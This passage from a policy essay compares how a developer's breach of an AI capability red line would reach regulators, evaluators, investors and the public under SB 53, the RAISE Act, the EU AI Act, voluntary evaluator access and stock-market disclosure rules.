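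If a publicly traded developer had told investors that none of its models could help design a pathogen, repeating that claim after last month's result would be risky. A developer that had never discussed the subject might have nothing to correct. A general warning that its models "could" develop dangerous abilities might not protect a developer, because some US courts have found such warnings misleading when the event they warned of had already happened. Companies can respond by making their statements vaguer, which would give the public less information.

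The duties also cover only facts that a reasonable investor would consider important. A breach that could lead to a large fine or an order to delete the model would probably qualify. Today's rules impose no such penalty for having the model, and investors might even see it as a sign of technical strength. A binding red line would therefore make a stock market listing more informative, because a breach would threaten the company's profits.

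### Who would learn of last month's breach

The table assumes that the developer is large, does business in all three jurisdictions and has an arrangement with evaluators like Anthropic's.

| Arrangement | Who learns | When | From whom | May they tell the public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, quarterly summary | California's Office of Emergency Services | Usually within three months, if the summary mentions it | The developer | They may pass it to other parts of government |
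| SB 53, incident report | The same office | Within 15 days, but a test result probably doesn't count | The developer | Only in a yearly account without company names |
| SB 53, staff reports | Managers, the attorney general or federal authorities | When an employee decides to report it | An employee | The law doesn't protect employees who tell the press |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | Quarterly, or within 72 hours if it counts as an incident | The developer | They may pass it to other parts of government |
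| EU AI Act and Code | The EU's AI Office | Unclear for a model that is only used internally | The developer | Confidentiality rules limit what they can publish |
| Evaluators with METR's access | Six people inside the company | When they find it | Company records and staff | Yes, subject to narrow redactions |
| Evaluators with SecureBio's access | Outside specialists | If it falls within their review | Material that the company shares | Only with the company's approval |
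| Stock-market listing | Investors and everyone else | In a later filing, if it matters to investors | The developer | It is public already |

In five of the eight rows, the information comes from the developer. Under those arrangements, staying quiet is no longer enough for a violator, which may have to file something misleading. That deters a company that expects an employee or investigator to expose the lie. But the arrangements still depend on the developer reporting truthfully, as would a shared limit based on perplexity if each company measured its own score.

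Employees and evaluators with METR's level of access can partly replace self-revelation. The earlier formula gives a rough idea of how much they could add. If the suspicion again starts at 20 per cent and nine violators in ten would file a reassuring report, such a report lowers it only to 18 per cent. If evaluators would find and publish half of the breaches that developers conceal, the suspicion falls to 10 per cent when neither they nor the developer reports a breach. If they would find and publish nine-tenths, it falls to about 2 per cent. But if evaluators find every breach and the company can stop them from saying so, the public's suspicion stays at 18 per cent.

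Voluntary access is also weak because a developer with something to hide can decline to offer it. Anthropic's willingness to admit METR is some evidence that Anthropic has less to hide, but it is no evidence about a company that has invited nobody. If most large developers accepted evaluators on METR's terms, a refusal would start to look suspicious, much as silence does in the theory of unravelling. A law could make that pressure unnecessary by requiring every large developer to admit evaluators it had not chosen and to let them publish.
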